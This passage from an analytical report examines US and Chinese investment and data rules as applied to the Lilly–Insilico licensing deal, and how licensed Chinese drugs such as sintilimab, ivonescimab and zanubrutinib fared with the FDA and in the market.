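China's foreign ministry told Reuters that the country acts to avoid losing control of technology in sensitive fields. Bessent gives a similar reason for the American proposal. The Chinese draft would keep certain technologies in the country, while the American one would restrict American investment in China.

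### The Lilly–Insilico contract under these rules

The rules affect each part of the arrangement differently.

| Part | Position in early December 2026 | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| License | Legal in the United States; China probably requires registration | Passage of BINSA, for later deals |
| Joint research | Legal | The Treasury's definition of a joint venture; who owns the results |
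| Lilly's shares | Lilly may keep them | For new purchases, the final rule and how Lilly buys |
| Data about Americans | Bulk genetic data can't go to Shanghai | What data Lilly shares and who can see it |
| Data from China | Molecule data can mostly leave; patient and gene data need filings | China's export rules; whether the research uses Chinese patients' genes |

Under the license, Lilly pays cash for rights to existing molecules, a kind of deal that the Treasury's draft exempts. The draft also would not apply because the contract was signed in March 2026. BINSA would probably not apply either, unless the companies later changed the contract so much that the Treasury treated it as a new deal. The Federal Trade Commission's clearance offers no protection under these rules, because that review was about competition.

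The drugs Lilly licensed are oral and preclinical, and nothing published about China's October draft suggests that it covers ordinary pills. Insilico's filing duties in China depend on which of its companies owns the patents. If the Shanghai subsidiary owns them, the license to Lilly is a technology export. If a company abroad owns them, the export happened earlier, when the group transferred the rights to that company.

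Lilly and Insilico have announced no jointly owned business for their joint research, and Lilly will pay Insilico through milestones and royalties, so the program looks more like paid research than a joint venture. But Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator, argues in *Trump's latest China crackdown puts American lives on the line* (2026) that the Treasury's wording could turn partnerships with common licensing terms into prohibited joint ventures. Contracts in which both sides share costs and decisions seem most exposed. Innovent's deal with Takeda, in which Innovent pays 40% of one drug's development costs, would be harder to classify if Takeda were American.

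Lilly and Insilico have not disclosed who owns the research results, which could matter if Lilly wants to add targets after the final rule takes effect. BINSA names drug discovery platforms, so a new agreement of this type would be an obvious subject for review. China's export rules could also apply if Insilico gave Lilly its software or methods rather than the molecules they produce.

Lilly bought its 0.29% stake in Insilico in December 2025, when the outbound program covered AI but not biotechnology. The purchase would have been a problem only if Insilico's AI met the program's thresholds for use or computing power and no exception applied. The new rules are not retroactive, so they would not force Lilly to sell.

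A further purchase is harder to judge because the Treasury would first have to decide whether Insilico's Cayman parent is a Chinese company. Under the current program, a parent can count as Chinese if more than half of its revenue, income or spending comes through Chinese businesses. The COINS Act replaces that test with one based on ownership, according to JD Supra's *FY 2026 NDAA Includes New Statutory Framework for Outbound Investment Restrictions*. No single Chinese owner is known to hold half of Insilico. The outcome may therefore depend on where the Treasury thinks the company is headquartered, and Hong Kong counts as China.

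If Insilico counts as Chinese, the AI ban would probably apply to it more easily than the biotechnology ban. The biotechnology ban covers only work that uses a biological system to produce or modify a drug, and chemists can make a pill without one. Under a strict reading, tests on cells and animals could be enough, but a lenient reading would exempt much of Insilico's work. The AI ban has no such limit. Insilico could reply that its AI developers work in Canada and the Middle East, but its parent owns those operations too.

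Even then, Lilly could probably buy a few more shares on the stock exchange. Buying new shares directly from Insilico, or getting a board seat along with them, would be much riskier.

**Data transfers.** Suppose Lilly wants Insilico to look for a target in the genomes of 5,000 American patients. Lilly can't give staff at Insilico's Shanghai subsidiary access, because the subsidiary is Chinese and the number of patients is far above the limit of 100. Sending the data to Insilico's Canadian subsidiary might be legal, again depending on whether the parent counts as Chinese. Lilly would also need a contract that bars that subsidiary from passing the data on to China.

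Lilly chooses the targets, so it could run the search itself and tell Insilico only the name of the target protein, which is not personal data. If the companies work this way, the American rule would hardly affect them, but they have not disclosed what Lilly shares.

Insilico's designs and laboratory results move between Shanghai and its AI teams abroad. Most describe molecules, so China's privacy and genetic rules don't apply to them. They may still count as technology, and sending technology from a Shanghai subsidiary to another part of the group can count as an export. Sending Chinese patients' data abroad would require the filings described above, even if the data went only to Abu Dhabi. This requirement will matter more if the licensed drugs enter trials in China.

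The BIOSECURE Act would affect the contract only if Insilico or one of its more than 40 contractors appeared on a government list. Lilly has the right to manufacture the drugs, so it could make them without a listed contractor and still sell them to federal agencies.

### The case for restriction

Congress's National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology makes the most detailed case for concern. It studied 57 deals between Western drugmakers and Chinese companies from January 2023 to October 2026 and found that buyers were paying earlier in development and increasingly relying on preclinical data. Its concern, as Bettelheim summarizes it, is a "flywheel effect" in which royalties and joint venture shares pay for new Chinese laboratories, which then attract more scientists and deals. The commission says that shared know-how helped China take the lead in cars, semiconductors and industrial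 chemicals.

The commission fears that the United States will come to depend on China for new medicines. In an earlier report, it imagined China withholding a breakthrough drug from Americans during a conflict over Taiwan. China's October proposal makes the worry more realistic because it would let officials stop some technologies from leaving the country.

A license partly addresses this fear. Lilly is allowed to make Insilico's drugs anywhere, and it is building plants for active ingredients in Texas and Alabama. Once Lilly has the molecule and the production method, China would struggle to cut off the supply. The United States depends on China for the ingredients of many older medicines, but limits on licensing new drugs would not change that. The commission's argument is stronger for future drugs. If American laboratories close because buyers prefer Chinese ones, the next generation of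 drugs would be available only on terms that China accepts.

Moolenaar says that American laboratories are already standing empty. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains* (2026), he praised the Treasury's draft rules and urged Congress to pass BINSA. Licensing from the rest of the world seems to have shrunk in 2025 while licensing from China grew, which gives his claim some support. But this doesn't prove that laboratories closed because of China, since high interest rates and weak investor demand could also have emptied them.

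Jocelyn Ulrich of PhRMA, the American drugmakers' lobby, replies that China is adding to the world's research capacity without replacing American leadership. PhRMA's members buy many of the Chinese drugs, so they have an interest in this view. It also seems too optimistic about the smaller American companies that compete with Chinese ones for the same licensing budgets.

The Treasury also cites more direct security risks, including biological weapons and brain-computer interfaces that could be used for surveillance. These are good reasons to control dangerous pathogens, but much weaker ones to control investment in a company that makes obesity pills. Ulrich and Blunt both want the rule narrowed to technologies with a clear military use. Supporters of the rule could answer that the same staff and equipment can often do both military and civilian work, which makes a narrow rule hard to enforce.

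The Treasury's draft would also miss most of the money and know-how that worries the commission, because it moves through licenses, which the draft does not restrict. Arcstone's count suggests that the draft would affect only about one large deal in six. The commission calls the draft "a prudent step", but its evidence better supports something closer to BINSA.

### The case against

Blunt warns that American patients could wait longer for new treatments and have fewer trials to join. He doesn't estimate how many drugs they would lose, and the effect is probably smaller than he suggests, because a European or Japanese drugmaker could license the same medicine and sell it in the United States. Patients would lose more if an American start-up were the only company willing to develop a drug.

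The harm to American companies is easier to believe for the same reason. Ma Ya, a partner at Freshfields, expects the rules to give European buyers an advantage. American investors would have to find drugs elsewhere, usually at a higher cost. Higher costs would not necessarily make medicines more expensive, because companies set prices by what customers will pay, but they could reduce the number of drugs companies try.

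Jasmine Choi of Eurasia Group, which advises companies on political risk, expects a shift toward narrower licenses for later-stage drugs. Those cost more upfront, so Lilly can afford them more easily than a start-up with $100 million. The draft could therefore strengthen the largest drugmakers while hurting the small American companies it is supposed to protect.

Many of the people making this argument would lose money under the rule. RA Capital, for example, runs a business in Shanghai that helps companies carry out trials in China. The best evidence for the argument is the deals that have already stalled, though some of those may go ahead once the final rule is clear.

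American biotechnology companies also have differing interests. Some build their business on a Chinese drug, while others are trying to sell Lilly their own drug in competition with a cheaper Chinese one. Wu (2026), in *At BIO, tension over China biotech deal regulation looms*, found investors and executives worried that blanket bans would discourage American entrepreneurs, but a company competing with a Chinese drug might well welcome a ban.

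Blunt also notes that the United States had a $3.7 billion trade surplus with China in pharmaceuticals in 2025 and concludes that China depends on America for medicines. The surplus is weak evidence of dependence, because it measures what the medicines are worth rather than how much they are needed. A small shipment of a patented cancer drug can be worth more than the ingredients for millions of antibiotic pills, yet a hospital may find the antibiotics much harder to do without.

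His better argument is that Chinese companies would not abandon their drugs if Americans stopped investing. They could turn to other foreign partners or build their own factories and sales forces. The commission could reply that American money and advice still speed this up. But the strongest Chinese companies can also raise money from stock market listings and upfront license payments, so losing American share purchases alone would probably slow them only a little.

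## What happens to licensed drugs after signing

After signing, the buyer has to turn the Chinese company's results into an application that regulators elsewhere will accept, while the Chinese company waits for payments that mostly depend on the buyer's trials. Researchers have published little on how often this succeeds for Chinese drugs, so much of the evidence comes from individual cases.

### From handover to approval or return

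The licensor first hands over its laboratory and animal data, any trial results and the production method. For a pill, the method is a series of chemical reactions that another factory can copy fairly easily. For an antibody, the licensor also ships the living cells that make it, and the buyer has to prove that the cells produce the same protein in a new factory.

Handing over a licensed drug can trigger a large payment. DIA Global Forum's *Around the Globe* lists a $300 million payment in July 2025 for LM-299, a cancer antibody. LaNova of Shanghai earned it by completing the transfer to Merck. Insilico seems to have booked most of Lilly's upfront payment as revenue by June 30, so it has probably handed over much of what Lilly bought.

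A licensed drug that has not entered trials is developed much like any other drug. If a drug has already been through trials in China, the buyer must find out whether the results hold elsewhere, because patients in other countries may differ in genes, body weight and previous treatments. Sometimes a bridging study is enough. This small trial in the new population checks whether the same dose produces similar drug levels in the blood and similar side effects.

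For cancer drugs, regulators often want a multiregional trial, in which hospitals in several countries follow a single plan. China took part in 291 such trials in 2023, according to *Technological and industrial trends in China's pharmaceutical sector*.

Morgan Lewis warns that a buyer can sometimes avoid a milestone payment by redesigning its trials. For example, if a contract promises $40 million when Phase 3 starts, a buyer that runs one combined Phase 2/3 trial might argue that no Phase 3 trial ever started. Licensors also face the risk that a competitor will acquire the buyer. Han Kun (2025) describes disputes in which buyers demand the upfront payment back, for example because they think the licensor misrepresented the drug. Many contracts make the payment non-refundable.

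If development goes badly or too slowly, the rights may return to the licensor. Of the contracts with specific development duties that Gu and colleagues reviewed, about 31% explicitly tied those duties to a right to end the deal. The licensor also needs the buyer's cooperation to take a drug back. Two-thirds of the contracts that specified who would hold the marketing approval named the buyer, so the licensor may need the buyer to transfer the approval as well as the data.

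### How much money arrives

No published study seems to follow a large group of Chinese licenses over time and add up what buyers paid. *Evolution and associated factors of out-licensing deals by Chinese biopharmaceutical companies*, by Yu, Pei and colleagues, covers 210 deals from 2005 to 2025 with a total announced value of $214 billion. The study examined factors associated with a high announced value, not how much licensors eventually received. It included only deals with disclosed financial terms, and it must leave out many others, since PharmCube counted 157 deals in 2025 alone.

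Evidence on terminations is just as limited. Caixin's *Canceled Contracts Upset Chinese Drugmakers’ Overseas Push* (2023) reported that several contracts had ended that year, but a list of cancellations isn't enough to calculate a termination rate.

The table shows four well-known licenses whose terms are public. They are not a representative sample, so their average would mean little. For all but ImmuneOnco, the known payment is the upfront one, and the licensor may have received somewhat more.

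| License | Known payment | Headline value | Share | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sintilimab, Innovent to Lilly, 2020 | $200 million | $1.0 billion | 20% | Lilly returned it |
| Tislelizumab, BeiGene to Novartis, 2021 | $650 million | $2.2 billion | 30% | Novartis returned it |
| Ivonescimab, Akeso to Summit, 2022 | $500 million | $5 billion | 10% | Still in trials abroad |
| Two antibodies, ImmuneOnco to Axion, 2024 | $35 million | over $2 billion | under 2% | ImmuneOnco took them back |

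In July 2025 the Shanghai company ImmuneOnco received a $10 million milestone payment because American regulators had cleared one of its licensed antibodies for a Phase 1 trial. Six months later the company announced that the license had ended, Caixin reported. Competition may have contributed, since the antibody blocks nearly the same pair of targets as ivonescimab, which was years ahead.

A returned drug can still succeed. Novartis returned tislelizumab, a cancer antibody, to BeiGene in September 2023. BeiGene won approval for it in the United States six months later and now sells it there itself. Citeline's *Deal Terminations Not The End Of The Road For Licensed Drugs* found that about half of drugs stayed in development after a partner left, and that 14% of the drugs from terminated deals won approval. The study is several years old and covers licensors worldwide, so it is only a rough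 guide to Chinese drugs.

Scientific failure is probably the main reason milestones go unpaid. *Current landscape of innovative drug development and regulatory support in China* cites an analysis of 75 drug projects in which only 17% of Phase 2 trials succeeded, even lower than Norstella's 28%.

It is too early to judge the deals of 2025 and 2026. Cancellations take time, and the trade is growing so fast that most contracts are young, so most deals can still eventually fail even if few have been terminated today. Chinese companies signed 51 deals in 2022, 80 in 2023, 94 in 2024 and 157 in 2025. If companies ended 10% of their remaining deals every year, about 56 of those 382 deals, or 15%, would have ended by the end of 2025, and 65% would end within ten years of signing.

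The payments will take even longer to judge. The law firm Goodwin (2026), which tracks licensing worldwide, found that sales milestones made up 64% of the value of early-stage deals in 2025. For a preclinical drug, those payments are at least a decade away.

### Sintilimab and the missing comparison

Sintilimab is an antibody that blocks PD-1, a protein on immune cells that tumors exploit to avoid attack. Innovent and Lilly were already selling it together in China when Lilly licensed the rights for the rest of the world in August 2020. Lilly paid $200 million upfront and promised up to $825 million more.

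The application to the FDA relied mainly on ORIENT-11, a Phase 3 trial in 397 Chinese patients with advanced lung cancer. All of them received chemotherapy, and researchers randomly assigned them to also receive either sintilimab or a placebo. Median progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies, was 8.9 months with sintilimab and 5.0 months with the placebo.

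The FDA objected that all of the patients were from one country, and few American patients have the same background and medical history. It also objected that Innovent had tested sintilimab against chemotherapy alone. By then, American doctors were already giving similar patients chemotherapy with Keytruda, Merck's PD-1 antibody, which had been shown to extend lives, so ORIENT-11 would have given them very little help in choosing between the two antibodies.

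In February 2022 the FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that Lilly should run another trial of sintilimab before approval. The FDA refused the application the next month and recommended a trial in several countries, designed to show that patients on sintilimab lived about as long as those on the standard treatment. Such a trial would have taken years, and sintilimab would then have entered a market that already had several PD-1 drugs. Lilly returned the rights outside China to Innovent.

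The sintilimab trial's comparison with chemotherapy was at least as serious a problem as its location in China, though people often cite the case as proof that the FDA rejects Chinese data. If Lilly had run the same trial entirely in the United States, the FDA would probably still have asked how sintilimab compared with Keytruda.

### Ivonescimab's Chinese results abroad

Akeso's antibody ivonescimab blocks both PD-1 and VEGF, a protein that helps tumors grow blood vessels. Summit Therapeutics, a small company in Miami, licensed it in December 2022 for $500 million upfront. According to MarketWatch's *FDA declined to approve one of biotech's most closely watched cancer drugs* (2026), the deal covered the United States, Canada, Europe and Japan and could cost Summit up to $5 billion.

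Akeso and Summit have tested the drug in several Phase 3 lung cancer trials. Four of them show how testing expanded from China to other countries.

| Trial | Patients | Treatments compared | Median time to progression or death | Effect on survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARMONi-2 | 398, all in China | Ivonescimab or Keytruda | 11.1 or 5.8 months | Significantly longer |
| HARMONi-6 | 532, all in China | Chemotherapy with ivonescimab or another PD-1 drug | 11.1 or 6.9 months | Significantly longer |
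| HARMONi | 438, in China and the West | Chemotherapy with ivonescimab or a placebo | 6.8 or 4.4 months | Not significant |
| HARMONi-3, squamous group | 603, about 60% in North America and Europe | Chemotherapy with ivonescimab or Keytruda | 10.4 or 6.4 months | Not yet significant |

The HARMONi-2 trial made ivonescimab famous. The drug cut the risk of progression by 49% compared with Keytruda, according to The ASCO Post's *Ivonescimab, a Dual-Targeting Bispecific Antibody, Improves Progression-Free Survival in Squamous NSCLC*. In September, Gardner (2026) reported in *Akeso, Summit cancer drug confirms lung cancer survival benefit* that newer data showed patients also lived longer.

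The HARMONi-6 trial enrolled patients with squamous lung cancer, which starts in the flat cells lining the airways. BioPharm International's *Ivonescimab Improves Overall Survival in Phase 3 HARMONi-6 Trial for Squamous NSCLC* (2026) reported median survival of 27.9 months with ivonescimab and 23.7 months with the other drug. All the patients were in China, so ESMO Daily Reporter's *First-line ivonescimab plus chemotherapy improves progression-free survival in squamous NSCLC* called for data from a global trial.

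**The American refusal.** Summit's first application to the FDA relied on HARMONi, a trial of ivonescimab in patients whose cancer had a mutation in the EGFR gene and had worsened after a targeted drug. Ivonescimab delayed progression by more than two months. But its effect on survival was not statistically significant in Summit's final preplanned analysis, meaning chance could reasonably explain it.

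Regulators worried most about the results in Western patients. In the first analysis of these 165 people, the hazard ratio for death, which compares the rate of deaths in two groups, was 0.98, meaning almost no difference. The ratio improved to 0.84 and then to 0.76 with longer follow-up, according to Fierce Pharma's *Summit Therapeutics updates ivonescimab survival data ahead of FDA decision date*.

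That trend is encouraging, but the group is too small to be conclusive. Even if all 165 patients had died, giving the most precise estimate possible, the 95% confidence interval around 0.76 would run from about 0.56 to 1.03. Summit had also done the later analyses after seeing the earlier ones. If companies could keep checking until a result looked good enough, some useless drugs would pass by luck.

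The FDA refused to approve Summit's ivonescimab on November 15, 2026. According to an analyst quoted by MarketWatch, the agency had told Summit beforehand that it wanted a statistically significant gain in survival. Safety doesn't seem to have been the main problem. secwatch.observer's *FDA issues Complete Response Letter for Summit's ivonescimab BLA in EGFR-mutant NSCLC* (2026) reported that four patients on ivonescimab and five on the placebo died from causes linked to treatment. The day after the refusal, Akeso's shares fell 22% and Summit's fell 10%.

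Fifteen days after the refusal, Summit announced results for the squamous group in HARMONi-3, the first global comparison of ivonescimab with Keytruda. Gardner (2026) reports in *Summit shares rebound with frontline lung cancer data* that ivonescimab reduced the risk of progression or death by 30% compared with Keytruda, and that the benefit was consistent in Asian and other countries. An independent committee assessed whether each patient's cancer had grown, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Ivonescimab beat Keytruda by four months, weeks after an FDA rejection* (2026).

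In HARMONi-6, the closest Chinese trial, the median delay was 4.2 months and the reduction in risk was 40%, compared with 4.0 months and 30% in HARMONi-3. The Chinese result therefore largely held up abroad, though the two trials used different PD-1 drugs as the comparison. This is good evidence that a result from only Chinese patients can apply to others.

The HARMONi-3 results for ivonescimab may not yet be enough for FDA approval. They show only a favorable trend in survival, and the FDA has just rejected a different application with the same weakness. The case from HARMONi-3 is stronger because ivonescimab beat an active drug that American doctors already use. Results for patients with non-squamous cancer are due in the first half of 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA won't approve Summit, Akeso's ivonescimab* (2026). Chinese regulators have already approved ivonescimab for three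 uses in lung cancer.

### What the FDA wants from Chinese trials

American regulations allow approval based only on foreign data if the applicant shows that the results apply to American patients and medical practice, and that competent doctors ran the trials. The FDA must also be able to check the data, by inspecting the hospitals if necessary. Inspections can delay a decision, as in 2022, when the FDA postponed its decision on tislelizumab because pandemic travel limits kept its inspectors out of China.

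In draft guidance from September 2024, the FDA advised companies running multiregional cancer trials to enroll enough American patients and use treatments that reflect American practice. For common cancers, a company with a strong Chinese Phase 3 result should therefore expect to run another large trial, usually against the current standard American treatment. The ivonescimab refusal shows that including Western patients is not enough if the FDA has asked for evidence of longer survival and the trial doesn't provide it.

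The FDA is more flexible when a disease is rare in the United States. In 2023 it approved toripalimab, another Chinese PD-1 antibody, for a cancer of the upper throat that is much more common in southern China. The main trial took place entirely in Asia, but few American patients were available for a new trial, and the FDA had not approved any other drug for the disease.

Congress may make the rules stricter. In April 2026 the House Appropriations Committee passed a bill that would bar the FDA from considering trial data from China in support of an IND, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Innovative Drugs’ Int’l Growth, Marketing Still Need Progress* (2026). The bill had not become law by late September. Under the ban, a company that completed Phase 1 in China might have to repeat it elsewhere before starting American trials. At the average American cost and length given earlier, repeating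 the trial would add about $7 million and up to 28 months. The delay would matter more than the expense because it would erase most of the time saved by starting in China.

Lilly's drugs from Insilico are less exposed to these problems than a drug like sintilimab. They have not entered trials, so Lilly can choose the countries, comparison drugs and measures of success from the beginning. Insilico's own rentosertib will have more difficulty because its patient results come only from China.

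### Zanubrutinib, sold by its inventor

BeiGene invented zanubrutinib, a pill for blood cancers, in its Beijing laboratories. The drug blocks BTK, an enzyme that some cancerous blood cells need to survive. BeiGene ran the international trials itself, won the approvals and hired its own American sales force instead of licensing the drug to a multinational drugmaker.

BeiGene first gave the drug to patients in 2014, in Australia, so it had data from outside China early on. In November 2019 the FDA granted the drug accelerated approval for mantle cell lymphoma, a rare blood cancer. The FDA can grant this kind of approval on early evidence for a serious disease if the company does further trials. The main evidence for the drug was a trial of 86 patients in China, 84% of whom responded to treatment, supported by results from 32 patients in a trial in several countries.

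The larger sales came after ALPINE, a trial of 652 patients with a common type of leukemia in Europe, the United States, China and elsewhere. BeiGene compared zanubrutinib directly with ibrutinib, then the leading drug of its kind. After two years, 78% of patients on zanubrutinib were alive and their disease had not worsened, compared with 66% on ibrutinib. ALPINE tested zanubrutinib against the drug American doctors were using, which ORIENT-11 had not done for sintilimab.

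Zanubrutinib's sales reached $2.6 billion in 2024, about three-quarters of it in the United States, and passed $1 billion in a single quarter the next year. BeiGene keeps the profit, but it also paid the whole cost. By the end of 2024 it had accumulated losses of more than $8 billion across all its drugs, and it survived partly because investors kept supplying money. One of them, the American drugmaker Amgen, paid about $2.7 billion for a fifth of BeiGene's shares.

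According to 杜 and 伍, Chinese companies that sell new drugs abroad by themselves are extremely rare, and BeiGene is one of the few successes.

### Who earns what when a drug succeeds

Under an ordinary license, the buyer pays for most of the trials and keeps most of the profit from a successful drug. Goodwin found that median royalty rates in early-stage deals in 2025 ran from 4.5% in the lowest tier to 8% in the highest. A licensor can earn far more by sharing the profit or selling the drug on its own, but it can also lose money.

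The next table gives a simplified example that leaves out upfront and milestone payments. It assumes that production and similar costs take 20% of sales, and that the sales force and further research cost another $400 million a year. The royalty is 4.5% on the first $500 million of sales and 8% on the rest.

| Arrangement | Licensor's yearly result with sales of $1 billion | With sales of $300 million |
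|---|---|---|
| Royalties only | $63 million gain | $14 million gain |
| Equal share of profits and losses | $200 million gain | $80 million loss |
| Company sells the drug itself | $400 million gain | $160 million loss |

Legend Biotech and Johnson & Johnson split profits and losses equally on the cell therapy Carvykti outside Greater China. Legend began developing the therapy in Nanjing and signed the deal in 2017, receiving $350 million upfront. Carvykti's sales reached $963 million in 2024, but Legend made a loss that year. Innovent's 2025 deal with Takeda has a similar arrangement for one drug.

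Ivonescimab shows why licensors may regret selling early. In September 2026 AstraZeneca paid $2 billion for 10% of Summit, which values the company at about $20 billion. Summit's value comes mainly from ivonescimab, so investors think the rights it licensed from Akeso are worth several times the most Akeso could receive for them before royalties. Some of that gain rewards Summit for funding global trials that could have failed. Akeso also kept the Chinese market and will receive royalties on sales abroad.

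### Keeping more of the later work

Chinese commentators call early licensing "selling the seedlings", because the company gives up a drug before it reaches its full value. Many companies had little choice and couldn't insist on half the profit. BioSpace's *Big Pharma Provides Lifeline to Chinese Companies Struggling To Survive* reported that many were running out of money in 2023 and 2024, and that a foreign license was often their best chance of staying open.

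Others worry about the industry's future as well as the price. A drug researcher who had worked at Amgen and Pfizer told Huanqiu, a Chinese news outlet, that China would stay dependent on others in some fields if every company always licensed its drugs, but accepted licensing as a temporary step. Morrison Foerster's *When US$10 Billion Innovative Drug Licensing Deals Become the Norm* (2026) describes a similar argument, that Chinese companies should keep a role in developing and selling drugs abroad so that they learn to do both.

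Co-development, in which both companies work on the drug and often share its costs, is the most common compromise. Yu and colleagues found that co-development deals had about 2.3 times the headline value of otherwise similar deals, though the plausible range is wide, from 1.1 to 5 times. Better drugs may attract both higher prices and joint development, so adding a co-development clause would not necessarily raise a drug's price.

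Xu Ming, who co-wrote the study, said at a conference in Shanghai that 79% of Chinese out-licensing deals included some form of co-development, but only 7.1% included deep ties through shares. The 79% probably includes many deals in which the Chinese company has only a minor role. Li Yan of the Development Research Center, a government research body, said at the same event that Chinese companies remain relatively weak at running global trials, registering drugs abroad and building sales channels.

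Some companies are starting with easier markets. Shanghai Pharmaceuticals has spent five years setting up teams and subsidiaries in the Philippines, Vietnam, Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, where it hopes to sell other Chinese companies' products alongside its own. Sharing a sales network spreads the fixed costs that make selling alone so risky (see the table above). But these markets are much less profitable than the United States, so they can't replace a large American license.

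In its five-year plan for the industry, issued on September 18, 2026, the Chinese government set a target of at least five Chinese drugs with worldwide sales above $1 billion a year by 2030. Zanubrutinib and Carvykti have both passed that level, but whether they count may depend on how officials define a Chinese drug. Johnson & Johnson leads Carvykti's sales abroad, and BeiGene, which developed zanubrutinib, has renamed itself BeOne Medicines and moved its legal home to Switzerland.
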